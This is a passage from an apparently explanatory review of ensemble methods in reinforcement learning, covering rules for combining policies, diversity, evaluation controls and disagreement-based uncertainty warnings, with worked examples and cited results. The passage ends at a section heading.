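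π_new/μ_old = (π_old/μ_old) × (π_new/π_old).

Here μ_old is the token's probability in the program that generated the answer, π_old is its probability in the training program before any update, and π_new is its probability after some updates. The first ratio on the right reflects the mismatch between the programs, and the second reflects how much the updates have changed the model. The reward is for the whole answer, but training adjusts each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that this is a good approximation only while both ratios stay close to 1. A change in which experts are used can push either ratio away from 1, even if the experts themselves have hardly changed.

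Replay holds the choice of experts fixed, but it introduces a bias because the update improves the model with the recorded experts, whereas the finished model will choose its experts again. Replay is therefore worthwhile only if the instability it removes outweighs this bias.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When they updated the model only once per batch of answers, replay brought no gain, and simple training with the importance weight worked best. When they made several updates per batch, which speeds up learning, training needed both replay and a limit on large changes to stay stable. Replaying the experts that the training program had chosen before the updates worked better with two updates per batch, while replaying those chosen by the program that wrote the answers worked better with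 four or eight.

The result for single updates contradicts Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who found a clear benefit there. Zheng and colleagues point out that the earlier runs were short and that their own used less precise arithmetic to generate answers, which worsens the mismatch. The two teams also used different training objectives. In Ma, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a second starting model, the standard correction alone prevented collapse, and replay scored only 1.5 points higher. Replay may therefore matter most when the rest of the training method is fragile.

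Other remedies allow the gate to change. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2025 paper, considers freezing the gate but instead proposes a correction for router shift, the drift in expert choice during training. Developers can add the correction to different learning algorithms, and it made GRPO less likely to diverge. Recorded choices go out of date as the gate learns, so *PR2* (2026) adds a small predictor to each gate to estimate how that gate's choices are about to change. The model uses the predicted experts while writing, and the training program replays them, so updates also reach experts that are likely to become active soon. In tests on reasoning problems, this reduced the mismatch and improved stability and scores.

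## Combining the members: voting, averaging and selecting

A mixture-of-experts network learns to weight its experts, but policies trained separately need an explicit rule for combining their outputs into one action. The rule depends on what the policies output (a preferred action, a list of action values or a steering angle) and on whether those outputs are comparable.

### Majority vote and soft vote

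In a majority vote, every member votes for its preferred action and the action with the most votes wins. A soft vote also takes account of how strong each preference is. As in Leem and Kim's trading system, it averages the shares that each of the M members gives to an action, calculated with the softmax function:

P(a) = (1/M) × Σᵢ [exp(Qᵢ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Qᵢ(s, b))],

where Qᵢ is member i's action value and the inner sum covers every possible action b. The action with the highest P wins. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) calls this averaging of shares Boltzmann addition, and draws the action at random according to the averages instead of always taking the highest.

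The two votes can disagree. Suppose three members assign these values at the hospital junction:

| Member | Value of left | Value of right | Value of waiting | Share for left | Share for right | Share for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| Average | | | | 32% | 36% | 32% |

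Left wins the majority vote two to one, but right wins the soft vote. This is because right is a close second choice for all three members, while C gives left a much lower value than the alternatives. If the values are comparable, right is the better compromise.

A rank vote uses each member's ordering of the actions but not the size of the gaps between them. With three actions, each member gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Here left gets 4 points, right 3 and waiting 2.

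Designers can also combine the rules. *Heuristic Algorithm-based Action Masking Reinforcement Learning (HAAM-RL) with Ensemble Inference Method* (2024) describes a system that takes a majority vote among ten models if at least four choose the same action, and a soft vote otherwise.

### One member's scale can decide the vote

If C had trained on a reward in different units, all its values might be five times larger. C would still rank the actions in the same order, but its shares would become 0.5% for left, 27% for right and 73% for waiting. The averages would be 26%, 33% and 41%, so the robot would wait, although A and B both rank waiting last. The majority and rank votes wouldn't change. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) recommends voting for this reason.

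A soft vote limits the damage because each member of an ensemble of three can contribute at most a third of the total. Averaging the action values directly has no such limit. Neither does Boltzmann multiplication, a rule in Song and colleagues' survey that multiplies the members' shares instead of averaging them. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so this rule always gives the highest score to the action with the highest average value.

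Leem and Kim's traders have this problem. In the earlier calculation for traders that can't predict prices, holding won the soft vote because the hold specialist's reward multiplier was larger. Dividing that specialist's action values by three would make its preference as strong as the others', and the three actions would tie. A majority vote would also tie, since each specialist would vote for its own action.

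Specialists with different rewards therefore need calibration before a soft vote. One way is to record every member's action values in the same large set of states, then divide each member's values by its typical gap between the best and worst action. The divisor should be the same in every state, because recalculating it for each one would make a specialist's action values look far apart even where they are almost equal. Some members may have no common scale, as *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) argues about agents that combine different ethical theories.

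Calibration also doesn't identify which specialist is relevant. In a lift, the corridor and ward specialists could outvote the lift specialist by two to one. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall, where one network favours turning left and another favours turning right. Fixed weights don't solve this, so each network also produces a "decision value" for how much its choice matters in the current state. The system multiplies each network's action values by its decision value, then adds the results. Near the wall, the collision network gets a large weight because the robot will crash if it does nothing.

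### Averaging two good actions into a bad one

Members that output a steering angle rarely propose exactly the same number, so counting votes doesn't work. The simplest alternative is to average the proposals:

a* = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M)/M.

Suppose a trolley blocks every direction between 20° left and 20° right. One member steers 30° left and another 30° right. Either would avoid the trolley, but their average is 0°, so the robot drives straight into it.

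Averaging probabilities avoids this failure. If the choices are left, right and straight on, and one member is certain of left and the other of right, the average gives left and right a probability of one half each and straight on a probability of zero.

Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by choosing the proposal with the most others close to it. They give each proposal a density,

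dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−(distance between aᵢ and aⱼ)²/r²),

where the sum includes the proposal itself and r sets how close two proposals must be to support each other. Suppose four members propose −32°, −30°, −27° and +30°, with negative angles to the left. If r is 5°, the densities are 2.22, 2.55, 2.07 and 1.00, so the robot steers 30° left and misses the trolley. The average would be about 15° left, which hits it. Density-based choice always selects an action that some member proposed.

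With only one member on each side, the densities tie. Choosing at random works if the robot keeps to that choice for a while. If it chooses again at every step, it may alternate between left and right and still hit the trolley.

The rule also depends on r. Duell and Udluft used 0.001 for controls scaled from −1 to 1, and Saphal and colleagues used 0.0001 in SEERL. At 0.001, two proposals that differ by 0.01 add practically nothing to each other's support. The choice is then close to arbitrary unless some proposals nearly coincide, which can happen when several members set a control to its limit.

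Two other rules, binning and elimination, also work by finding a cluster of proposals. Binning divides the range of actions into equal intervals and averages the proposals in the interval that contains the most. This becomes awkward with many controls, since five intervals for each of six joints make 15,625 bins. Elimination repeatedly removes the proposal furthest from the average until two remain, then averages those two or picks one. With only two members, nothing is removed, so elimination can fail in the same way as a plain average.

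Duell and Udluft tested these rules on a simulated gas turbine and on swinging a pole upright. They trained 25 policies for each task and combined all 25 at 500 successive points late in training. Many single policies performed badly, but every ensemble swung the pole up, some of them late or unsteadily. All the rules performed about equally well, including the plain average, so averaging doesn't always cause trouble. The 500 ensembles for each task came from the same 25 training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 500 independently trained ensembles would be.

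### Choosing by estimated value

Averaging action values is reasonable when the members share a reward and a learning algorithm. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020) trained five deliberately small networks to land a simulated spacecraft. Choosing the action with the highest average value worked better than using a single network, and continued to do so as training went on. They suggest that the networks had settled on different imperfect solutions. However, *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that majority voting worked better than averaging values on a different benchmark.

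Another rule executes the proposal with the highest estimated value. Saphal and colleagues' warning about independently trained members applies if each member estimates the value of its own proposal. Using a single judge avoids that problem. Roldan Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and reusing primitive behaviours to improve Hindsight Experience Replay sample efficiency*, did this with a simulated robot arm. Policies for simple skills, such as reaching, each proposed actions for a harder task. The new task's critic, a network that estimates action values, scored these proposals alongside the new policy's own, and the arm executed

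a* = the proposal a with the highest Q(s, a).

The new policy learned to push a block with 80% success in fewer than 20 training updates, while the standard method needed about 60. With an obstacle in the way, the new policy reached about 95% success and the standard method failed completely. But the arm used this rule only while exploring during training, and the tests measured the new policy acting alone.

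This difference matters because the highest of several uncertain estimates is often an overestimate. During training, the arm tries the overrated action and the critic can learn from the result. A robot that no longer learns would repeat the mistake.

### Favouring members with fewer recent errors

A fixed rule can't respond when a different member becomes the best one. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) addresses this by having a language model select and combine agents according to the situation. Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, instead weight each member by how well it has recently predicted rewards. Their ensemble contains five versions of DQN. Member i's reliability is

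Rᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/T),

where Lᵢ is its average squared prediction error and T, set to 0.3, controls how sharply the weights respond. The system smooths these numbers over time, keeps each between 0.2 and 0.5, and rescales them to add up to 1. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average value.

If one member has an error of 0.1 and the other four have errors of 0.4, the formula gives the first a reliability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.15. After the limits and rescaling, and ignoring the smoothing, the weights are 0.34 for the first and 0.17 for each of the others. The limits keep any member's weight at or below 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.2), or about 38%, so the method is closer to adjusting an average than to selecting one member.

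Jang and Kim tested an ensemble that weights its members by reliability scores on 26 Atari games whose objective or level of random interference changed every 200,000 steps. Its win rate was 50.5%, compared with 22.6% for a version built from Rainbow networks, 16.3% for SUNRISE (an earlier ensemble method) and 10.6% for a single Rainbow network. But the trained ensemble performed similarly when they replaced the weighting with a random choice of member. The gain may therefore have come mainly from training, in which the system used the same scores to assign each experience to a member.

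Recent error was also a weak guide to which member was best. The version of DQN that scored highest when trained alone was among the ensemble's two most reliable members in 51% of cases, compared with 41% when Jang and Kim shuffled the rankings. Low prediction error doesn't necessarily mean good decisions, since a robot that never moves can predict its reward of zero perfectly.

The scale of the errors matters here too. Jang and Kim had to rescale the error of one DQN version because its magnitude could differ from the others'. When specialists have different rewards, multiplying one specialist's reward by five multiplies its squared errors by 25, so it would lose influence for no good reason.

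A selector can instead judge members by the scores they earn. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* describes ESBAS, which picks one learning algorithm for each episode based on past performance. On the Atari game Q*bert, choosing among several DQN designs gave a better final result than any single design. However, a bad choice lasts for the entire episode.

### Giving a safety member a veto

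In an ordinary vote, two delivery specialists can outvote one collision specialist. A veto prevents this by removing unsafe actions before the other members vote. The veto can reuse Rietz and colleagues' tolerance, keeping an action only if its safety value is within ε of the best.

In the junction example, suppose the safety member rules out left. A and B then vote for right and C votes to wait, so right wins two to one. If the vote came first, left would win, the veto would block it, and the robot would have no action to take.

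This condition always leaves at least one action available, even when every action is dangerous. A fixed safety threshold could rule out every action, in which case the robot needs a fallback such as braking. A veto, like strict priority for safety, is reliable only if the safety member's estimates are accurate.

### How different the members should be

Voting needs members that make different mistakes but still agree often enough to produce a sensible choice. SEERL, which saves several policies from one training run, selects five of them using a score that combines each policy's errors with its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the others. Built on A2C, a standard learning algorithm, it beat a single A2C policy on all 15 Atari games listed. It also beat SAC on five of six simulated robot tasks, including Half Cheetah, a running robot, where it scored 11,658 to SAC's 7,269.

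Saphal and colleagues compared SEERL with ensembles of independently trained policies on Breakout and Half Cheetah. The independent policies differed more from one another than SEERL's did, and their ensembles scored lower. Saphal and colleagues conclude that the independent policies' preferred actions overlapped too little for voting to find a good one. When they tested different groups of three policies from a set of five, moderately diverse groups also did better.

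The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The independent policies also trained differently, so the first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The test of different groups used only Breakout.

### Training the average itself

Good members can still make a poor team if none of them learned to act as part of one. EPPO, a method from Yang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Applicable Reinforcement Learning*, trains the combined policy directly. It averages the action probabilities of K members,

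π̂(a|s) = (π₁(a|s) + … + π_K(a|s))/K,

and only this average acts during training. The method then minimises

Σₖ Lₖ + αL_ensemble + βL_overlap.

Lₖ is member k's own training loss, and L_ensemble is the same kind of loss for the average policy. L_overlap penalises members for favouring the same actions, and α and β set the balance between these terms. The overlap between two members is the product of the probabilities they give to an action, summed over all actions. Two members that both give left 90% and right 10% have an overlap of 0.82. If one instead gives left 10% and right 90%, the overlap falls to 0.18.

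Yang and colleagues compared EPPO with PPO, the single-policy algorithm it builds on, and with other ensembles. They used four members and averaged the scores over five training runs:

| Game | Single policy | Separate training, majority vote | Separate training, average | SEERL | EPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,175 | 678 | 815 | 1,128 | 1,984 |
| Amidar | 284 | 74 | 114 | 155 | 440 |
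| Pong | 20.8 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,110 | 364 | 563 | 928 | 1,881 |

The separately trained ensembles did much worse than a single policy. However, every method had the same total experience, so each member probably learned from only about a quarter of it, and so their low scores don't show that voting or averaging would fail with fully trained members. SEERL also scored below the single policy in all four games, so its earlier advantage may depend on the algorithm or settings.

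Training the average was only one reason for EPPO's success. Without L_ensemble, EPPO still scored 1,651 on Alien and 1,817 on Seaquest, but on Amidar it scored 312, only slightly more than the single policy.

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on carrying out large stock orders, using later market data than in training. On one dataset, EPPO's average reward was 5.99, compared with 4.57 for the single policy and 3.87 for EPPO without L_ensemble. On another, EPPO and SEERL scored almost the same, at 3.57 and 3.51. Adding members didn't always help. On the first dataset, EPPO averaged 4.42 with two members, 5.99 with four and 5.83 with eight.

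### Matching the rule to the members

| Kind of member | Suitable rule | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, separate actions, values on different scales | Majority or rank vote | Ignores how strong each preference is, and gives a poor winner if members rarely agree |
| Same task, comparable values | Soft vote or average of action values | A member with inflated values dominates |
| Specialists for single actions | Soft vote after calibration | The specialist with the largest reward multiplier wins if calibration is poor |
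| Specialists for different situations | A selector or weights that depend on the state | The wrong specialist takes control |
| Continuous actions, one good answer | Average of actions | Extreme proposals pull the average away from the good answer |
| Continuous actions, several good answers | Density-based choice | Arbitrary choices if r is too small, or switching back and forth after ties |
| Simple skills reused for a new task | Highest value according to one critic | The critic overestimates a bad action |
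| Members whose performance changes over time | Weighting by recent errors or scores | Predictable members gain weight without being better, or the weights change too late |
| A safety specialist among other members | Veto before the vote | Misses unfamiliar hazards or blocks too much |
| Policies that train together | Average of probabilities, trained as one policy | Members become too similar to add anything |

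## Testing whether specialisation made the agent more reliable

In a redundant ensemble, the other members can outvote one member's mistake. A specialist that decides alone in its region can't be outvoted, so it has to make fewer mistakes than each of those members to be as reliable as the redundant ensemble. How many fewer depends on how often the ensemble's members make mistakes at the same time.

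### The price of deciding alone

Suppose five redundant members each choose the wrong action in 10% of states, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members err, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four err. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 0.86%.

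Members that learned the same task rarely err independently. A simple model of a common cause has all five members acting as one in 30% of states, where they are either all right or, 10% of the time, all wrong. In the other 70%, they err independently. The errors of any two members then have a correlation of 0.3, and the majority is wrong with probability

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.0086 = 0.036.

Extra members barely help, because 3 of those 3.6 percentage points come from states where everyone errs together.

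The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Some states may be harder than others, so that each state has its own error rate, shared by all five members. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the same average error and correlation give a wrong majority 6.4% of the time. Counting wrong majorities directly is therefore safer than calculating them from pairwise correlations.

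In the 3.6% case, a lone specialist has to err in fewer than 3.6% of the states in its region to beat the vote. If the redundant members err independently, it has to err in fewer than 0.86%. The gate's mistakes also lower the error rate the specialist can have. Suppose the gate picks the wrong specialist in 5% of states, and the wrong specialist errs half the time. This adds 2.5 percentage points to the system's error rate, so the right specialist could err in only about 1.2% of its states for the system to match a vote that is wrong 3.6% of the time.

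These figures count a failure whenever most members are wrong, but with three or more actions, the wrong members may split their votes and let two correct members win. The figures also assume that each redundant member was fully trained. If five members divided one agent's experience, each would probably be worse. If each erred independently in 25% of states, a majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, no better than one well-trained agent.

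### The curse of diversity

Ensemble members can share experience so that each learns from the whole budget. Lin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten members. In each episode, one member chosen at random played, and all ten learned from a shared replay buffer, a store of recent experience. In most of the tasks, the members did worse than an agent trained alone, which Lin and colleagues call the curse of diversity. Voting didn't always make up the loss.

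They scored each trained ensemble in two ways to separate the members' own skill from the benefit of pooling. First, all ten members voted, or averaged their actions in the robot tasks. Then a member drawn at random for each test episode played it alone. The single agent's network was the same size as one member's.

Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method, does better than a single agent in some Atari games, and researchers had often credited its wider exploration. But in most of those games, its individual members were clearly worse than the single agent. Most of the advantage therefore came from the members' vote at test time, although wider exploration may have brought benefits that the members' weaker individual performance hid.

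The robot results depend partly on the buffer size. Lin and colleagues used 200,000 steps instead of the usual million because the effect was clearer with smaller buffers.

### Isolating the cause

To find out why ensemble members got worse, Lin and colleagues trained agents in pairs. The active agent played 90% of the episodes and the passive agent played 10%. Both learned from the same batches, drawn from a shared buffer, so any difference between them had to come from how much of the data each had generated.

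The passive agent did much worse. The gap was about as large as the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member, and games with a large gap in one comparison tended to have a large gap in the other. The pairs are a fair model of the ensemble because a single agent is equivalent to ten identical members, and a pair is equivalent to nine identical members and one different one. Training on only a small share of its own data is therefore enough to make an agent perform worse.

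In the hospital robot example, a member that overrates the left corridor would, if it were driving, go left, meet the trolley and correct its estimate. But if nine other members do most of the driving and avoid that corridor, its estimate can stay wrong.

Ensemble members did better than the passive agents, although both generated a tenth of the data they learned from. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that experience from ten different explorers is useful in itself, but that agents have difficulty learning from it.

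Three obvious remedies did not solve the problem. A larger buffer narrowed the gap in two robot tasks, but mostly not in the Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles had better members but gained less from voting. Drawing at least half of each member's training examples from its own play didn't help, probably because it reuses the same small set of experiences without adding new ones.

### Better learning, or less diversity

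The remedy that worked, Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning (CERL), makes each member predict the others' action values as a side task. Member i keeps a separate network but has ten outputs for each action instead of one. Its estimate of member j's values moves towards

r + γ × Qⱼ(s′, aⱼ),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, aⱼ is the action member j would take there and Qⱼ is member j's own estimate. Only a member's estimate of its own values affects how it acts. The side task is meant to give the network features that also work for behaviour it has rarely seen.

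In a simulated humanoid task, CERL cut the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to around 500. With voting or averaging, it also gave the best overall results in both Atari and the robot tasks. CERL added at most 5% more parameters to the Atari networks, but this doesn't explain the gain, because giving the ordinary ensemble the same number of extra parameters made almost no difference. Two other side tasks brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the content of the side task matters.

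*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* limits the diversity instead. Six policies divide 24,576 parallel simulations between them. One of them, the leader, learns from its own data and from that of the five followers. Each example gets an importance weight w, here the leader's probability of the action divided by that of the policy that took it. Uneven weights waste data, and the effective sample size measures how much is left:

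(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

Ten examples with equal weights count as ten, but if one has a weight of 5.5 and the other nine have 0.5 each, they count as about three.

In a task with a simulated robot hand, the earlier method, which didn't limit diversity, had an effective sample size of only 2% of its data. Penalising followers for diverging from the leader raised this to between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the penalty. The full method also rewards followers for remaining distinguishable, so that they don't all end up too close to the leader. When one robot arm reoriented an object, the full method scored 43.8 and the earlier method scored 38.8. With two arms, the scores were 35.3 and 5.1. The full method made no significant improvement on two other tasks, regrasping and throwing.

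Good individual members may not be necessary at all. Schmöcker and Dockhorn (2025), in *Cascade*, add members one at a time and train each newcomer to improve the group. The combined action is

λ × (the existing group's action) + (1 − λ) × (the newcomer's action),

where the newcomer chooses λ in each state, and the older members keep learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, the finished ensemble scored about 5,100. The oldest member scored about 3,200 alone, and all the others had negative scores. On a two-legged walker, the ensemble scored about 3,900 although no member scored much above 600 alone. A tester who judged these members separately would have thrown away a good ensemble.

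### Many students of one teacher

Training one policy and distilling it several times produces redundant ensemble members with less computation. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) give each student different random initial weights, train it to copy the teacher on a fixed set of states, and average the students' outputs. They wanted to know how well the average performs in situations absent from training.

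Their theorem covers tasks with a symmetry. Imagine a robot arm that reaches for a target from any direction. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are right, but the students train on only a few of the rotations. With a chosen level of confidence, the ensemble's shortfall from the best possible return in new situations is at most

K × (κ × C₁ + C₂/√N).

Here N is the number of students, and κ measures the largest distance from any rotation to the nearest one in training. C₁ and C₂ depend on the networks and the data, and C₂ also depends on the confidence level. Increasing the number of students from one to a hundred cuts the second term to a tenth, but does not fill the gaps in the training data.

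The remaining factor is

K = L_R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))),

where L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the ensemble's action can change when their inputs change a little. The theorem requires γL_T(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, which is a severe condition. With γ = 0.9 and L_T = 1, L_π has to be below 0.11, so the agent's action could hardly respond to changes in its position. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks, an action that is a single number, and a teacher that acts perfectly in the training situations. It is better evidence for which changes should help than for how well a real robot will do.

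Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a simulated arm with ordinary networks. These are average scores over 20 random seeds on unseen rotations, with κ calculated from the spacing of the training rotations:

| Rotations in training | κ | Students | Score on unseen rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
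| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

Scores on the training rotations were about 1.17 in every case, so they did not show these differences. One student with eight rotations did better than a hundred students with four. Larger ensembles raised the average but did not clearly make results more uniform across seeds. The standard deviation was 0.11 for one student, 0.08 for ten and 0.13 for a hundred.

Adding random data helped about as much as adding data that followed the symmetry. In a version where the arm's starting pose also varied, adding rotated copies of the training poses raised the score from 0.39 to 0.48, and adding random poses raised it to 0.49.

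The method also worked in Four Rooms, a maze game in which the doorways, the starting point and the goal change. The teacher scored 0.74 on unseen layouts. An ensemble of ten students beat a single student on all three sets of training data, and on one of them the ensemble scored 0.84 and the single student 0.72. Collecting the more varied data for the best comparison took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

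However, averaging couldn't make up for bad examples. The students did considerably worse when half of the recorded actions they copied came from a policy that only explored.

### Four controls

Distilled ensembles are cheap enough that a specialised ensemble should have to beat one. That is only one of the comparisons it needs, because specialists can outperform an ordinary agent through extra data, extra capacity or voting, none of which requires specialisation. Four controls separate these explanations:

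| Control | What to keep the same | What equal performance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A single policy | Total experience, total network size and any information about the current situation | Dividing the task brought no benefit |
| A redundant ensemble | Number and size of members, and total experience | The benefit came from having several members |
| A random gate | The members, how often each one acts and how long it stays in control | Matching specialists to situations brought no benefit |
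| Removing one specialist at a time | The other members, with a substitute chosen in advance | The others can do that specialist's work |

Comparing the ensemble only with a single policy of equal size can be misleading, because large networks are sometimes harder to train. When Schmöcker and Dockhorn trained their complete network from the start instead of adding members gradually, it reached only about half the score on the four-legged robot. It also did worse than an ordinary network. A tester should therefore try both a single policy of the usual size and one as large as the whole ensemble, and put as much effort into tuning them as into tuning the specialists.

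The redundant ensemble should use the aggregation rule that suits it, usually a vote or an average. Leem and Kim's trading study included this control, and the specialised trios still performed better. Pochelu, Petiton and Conche (2022), in *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control*, compared redundant ensembles, which averaged agents in groups of four, with the best single agent. Both methods involved training 400 agents. A builder with several trained policies can always keep only the best one, so an ensemble should outperform that policy too.

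A random gate used as a control should pick each specialist as often as the real gate does. If the real gate picks the corridor specialist for 80% of the steps, an even draw among three specialists would pick it for only 33%, and the score might fall just because the corridor specialist is the best all-round driver. Shuffling the real gate's choices among episodes or stretches of time avoids this. The shuffled gate should not switch at every step, since rapid switching can cause failures by itself. Jang and Kim's random choice of member was a simple control of this kind.

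Removing a specialist is most informative when the tester records results separately for each situation. If the lift specialist has specialised, removing it should make the robot worse in lifts and hardly affect it elsewhere. A small loss everywhere would suggest that the member had been acting as another general-purpose policy. The humanoid experiment that disabled a climbing expert followed this logic. No change is harder to interpret, because two specialists may be able to handle the same situation. Removing both would show whether this is the case.

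All four comparisons should include situations that were not in training. *DRED* (2024), a study of how to choose training levels for games and mazes, describes a single agent that recognises which level it is in and applies a policy specific to that level. Such an agent is in effect an ensemble of specialists, and it will generally fail on a new level. A specialised robot tested only in the building where it trained could pass all four comparisons because each specialist had memorised its own wing.

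### Spread and worst cases

Very different fleets can have the same average success rate. If twenty robots each fail on 5% of trips, the average failure rate is 5%, but it is also 5% if nineteen never fail and one always does. The tester therefore needs to measure both the spread between training runs and the worst episodes of each finished agent. Chan and colleagues' two measures, one for the spread of the middle half of results and one for the worst few results, can be used across runs and across episodes.

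The interquartile mean, a popular summary of Atari results that Lin and colleagues use for their overall scores, hides these failures. It discards the highest and lowest quarters of results and averages the rest. A single extreme score can't distort it, so it is good for comparing typical performance. But an algorithm could fail completely in a fifth of its runs without affecting the average, so a test of reliability has to report the lowest quarter as well.

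An interval around each figure shows how much it might change with new training runs. Lin and colleagues calculate theirs by bootstrapping. They draw runs at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, and recalculate the summary. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each draw has to be a whole training run, not a single test episode.

Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If 5% of training runs produce a dangerous robot, a test with five seeds has a 77% chance of missing the problem. For a finished robot, it takes about 350 independent test decisions without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.86%, the figure for five independent voters. Decisions on the same trip are rarely independent, so in practice the test needs more of them.

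### How choosing the best runs inflates results

Suppose the scores of a method's training runs are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten runs will score about 115 on average, and the best of a hundred about 125. If a research team tries a hundred versions of its specialised ensemble and ten of the baseline, and publishes the best of each, the ensemble will seem about 10 points better on average, even if both methods have this same distribution of scores.

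Averaging several selected runs reduces the problem but does not remove it. The best five of ten runs average about 107, and their range is less than half that of all ten. Selection therefore makes a method look both better and more consistent. This caution applies to Leem and Kim's trading results.

Selection is legitimate when it is part of the method, as when a company trains many agents and installs one, but it has to use different data from the final test. Pochelu and colleagues kept the two separate when they tested agents that control an electric motor or a small power grid. They picked the three best configurations on validation runs, retrained each with four random seeds, and measured the results on separate test runs. For the power grid, the test runs used different sunlight records.

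They also found that the single best ensemble out of a hundred depended too much on luck to show which way of building ensembles was better, so they compared the best tenth instead. By that measure, plain averaging of four agents with identical settings did as well as or better than giving more weight to agents with higher validation scores.

The headline figures are a 46% higher reward than the best single agent and 3.6 times less relative variation between seeds. Both are medians across four settings with quite different results. The ensemble's reward was 0.98, 1.38, 1.54 and 19.1 times the single agent's, so it did slightly worse in one setting, and the largest gain was far from typical. In one of the four settings, the ensemble's results also varied more between seeds than the single agent's did.

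## Using disagreement as a warning

An aggregation rule discards information about how far apart the members' outputs are. In a redundant ensemble, that spread can serve as a warning that a situation is hard or new. A monitor can measure the spread at every step and raise an alarm when it gets too large.

### Three measures of disagreement

The earlier vote at the hospital junction illustrates the measures. Members A and B voted to go left, and C voted to wait.

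The entropy of the votes is

H = −Σ v(a) ln v(a),

where v(a) is the share of members that vote for action a. It is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1.10 when three members choose three different actions. Here it is 0.64. Vote entropy doesn't depend on the scale of the members' action values, but it also takes no account of whether the choice matters. If left and right are worth the same, the members may split evenly although neither choice is a mistake.

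The variance of the action values shows which action the members disagree about:

V(s, a) = (1/M) × Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²,

where Q̄ is the average of the M members' values. The members valued left at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0, which gives a variance of 0.19. They valued right at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives less than 0.01. This measure does depend on the scale of the rewards. *UNIQ* (2026) describes a correction that divides the spread by a level that prediction errors on familiar data rarely exceed.

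If the members output probabilities, a monitor can measure the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's distribution πᵢ and the average distribution π̄:

D = (1/M) × Σᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄).

Suppose two members each assign a probability of 50% to left and 50% to right. Neither favours an action, but their probabilities match, so D is 0. If one instead assigns 90% to left and the other assigns 90% to right, the average is still 50% for each action, but D is 0.37. D therefore distinguishes disagreement between members from uncertainty that they all share.

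The divergence takes a lot of computation for robot policies that build up a movement gradually from random noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) estimate it with less. At each stage, such a policy computes a direction in which to adjust the movement. They follow one member through these stages, calculate the direction another member would have taken at each one, and add up the squared differences between the two, giving later stages more weight. With a small ensemble, this estimate detected failures with 8 percentage points higher accuracy than existing methods.

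### Why members differ where data were thin

Training pushes every member towards similar outputs in the states that the data cover. Elsewhere, training does not correct them, so their outputs depend on their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Robot policies trained in corridors two to three metres wide should agree there, but may behave quite differently from one another in a wide entrance hall.

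Similar networks may extrapolate in similar ways, so they can agree even when they are wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test with five copies of a network that predicts how a scene will develop. In situations typical of the task, the copies' disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with their error. In situations produced by random actions, which were further from the training data, the correlation was 0.03. Disagreement was therefore a useful guide to error near the training data but almost useless further away, where a warning matters more.

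Designers can also train members to disagree. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of critics on data from a normal simulation and from one with altered physics. A penalty discouraged the critics from fitting the altered data, so their estimates varied more on that data. Before deploying a robot, the researchers measured the variance of the critics' estimates on a small set of recordings from its intended environment. If the variance was above a threshold, they trained the robot on a wider range of simulated conditions and checked again. The penalty encourages disagreement only about the kinds of change that the designers simulated, so other changes may still go unnoticed.

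### Choosing a threshold and a response

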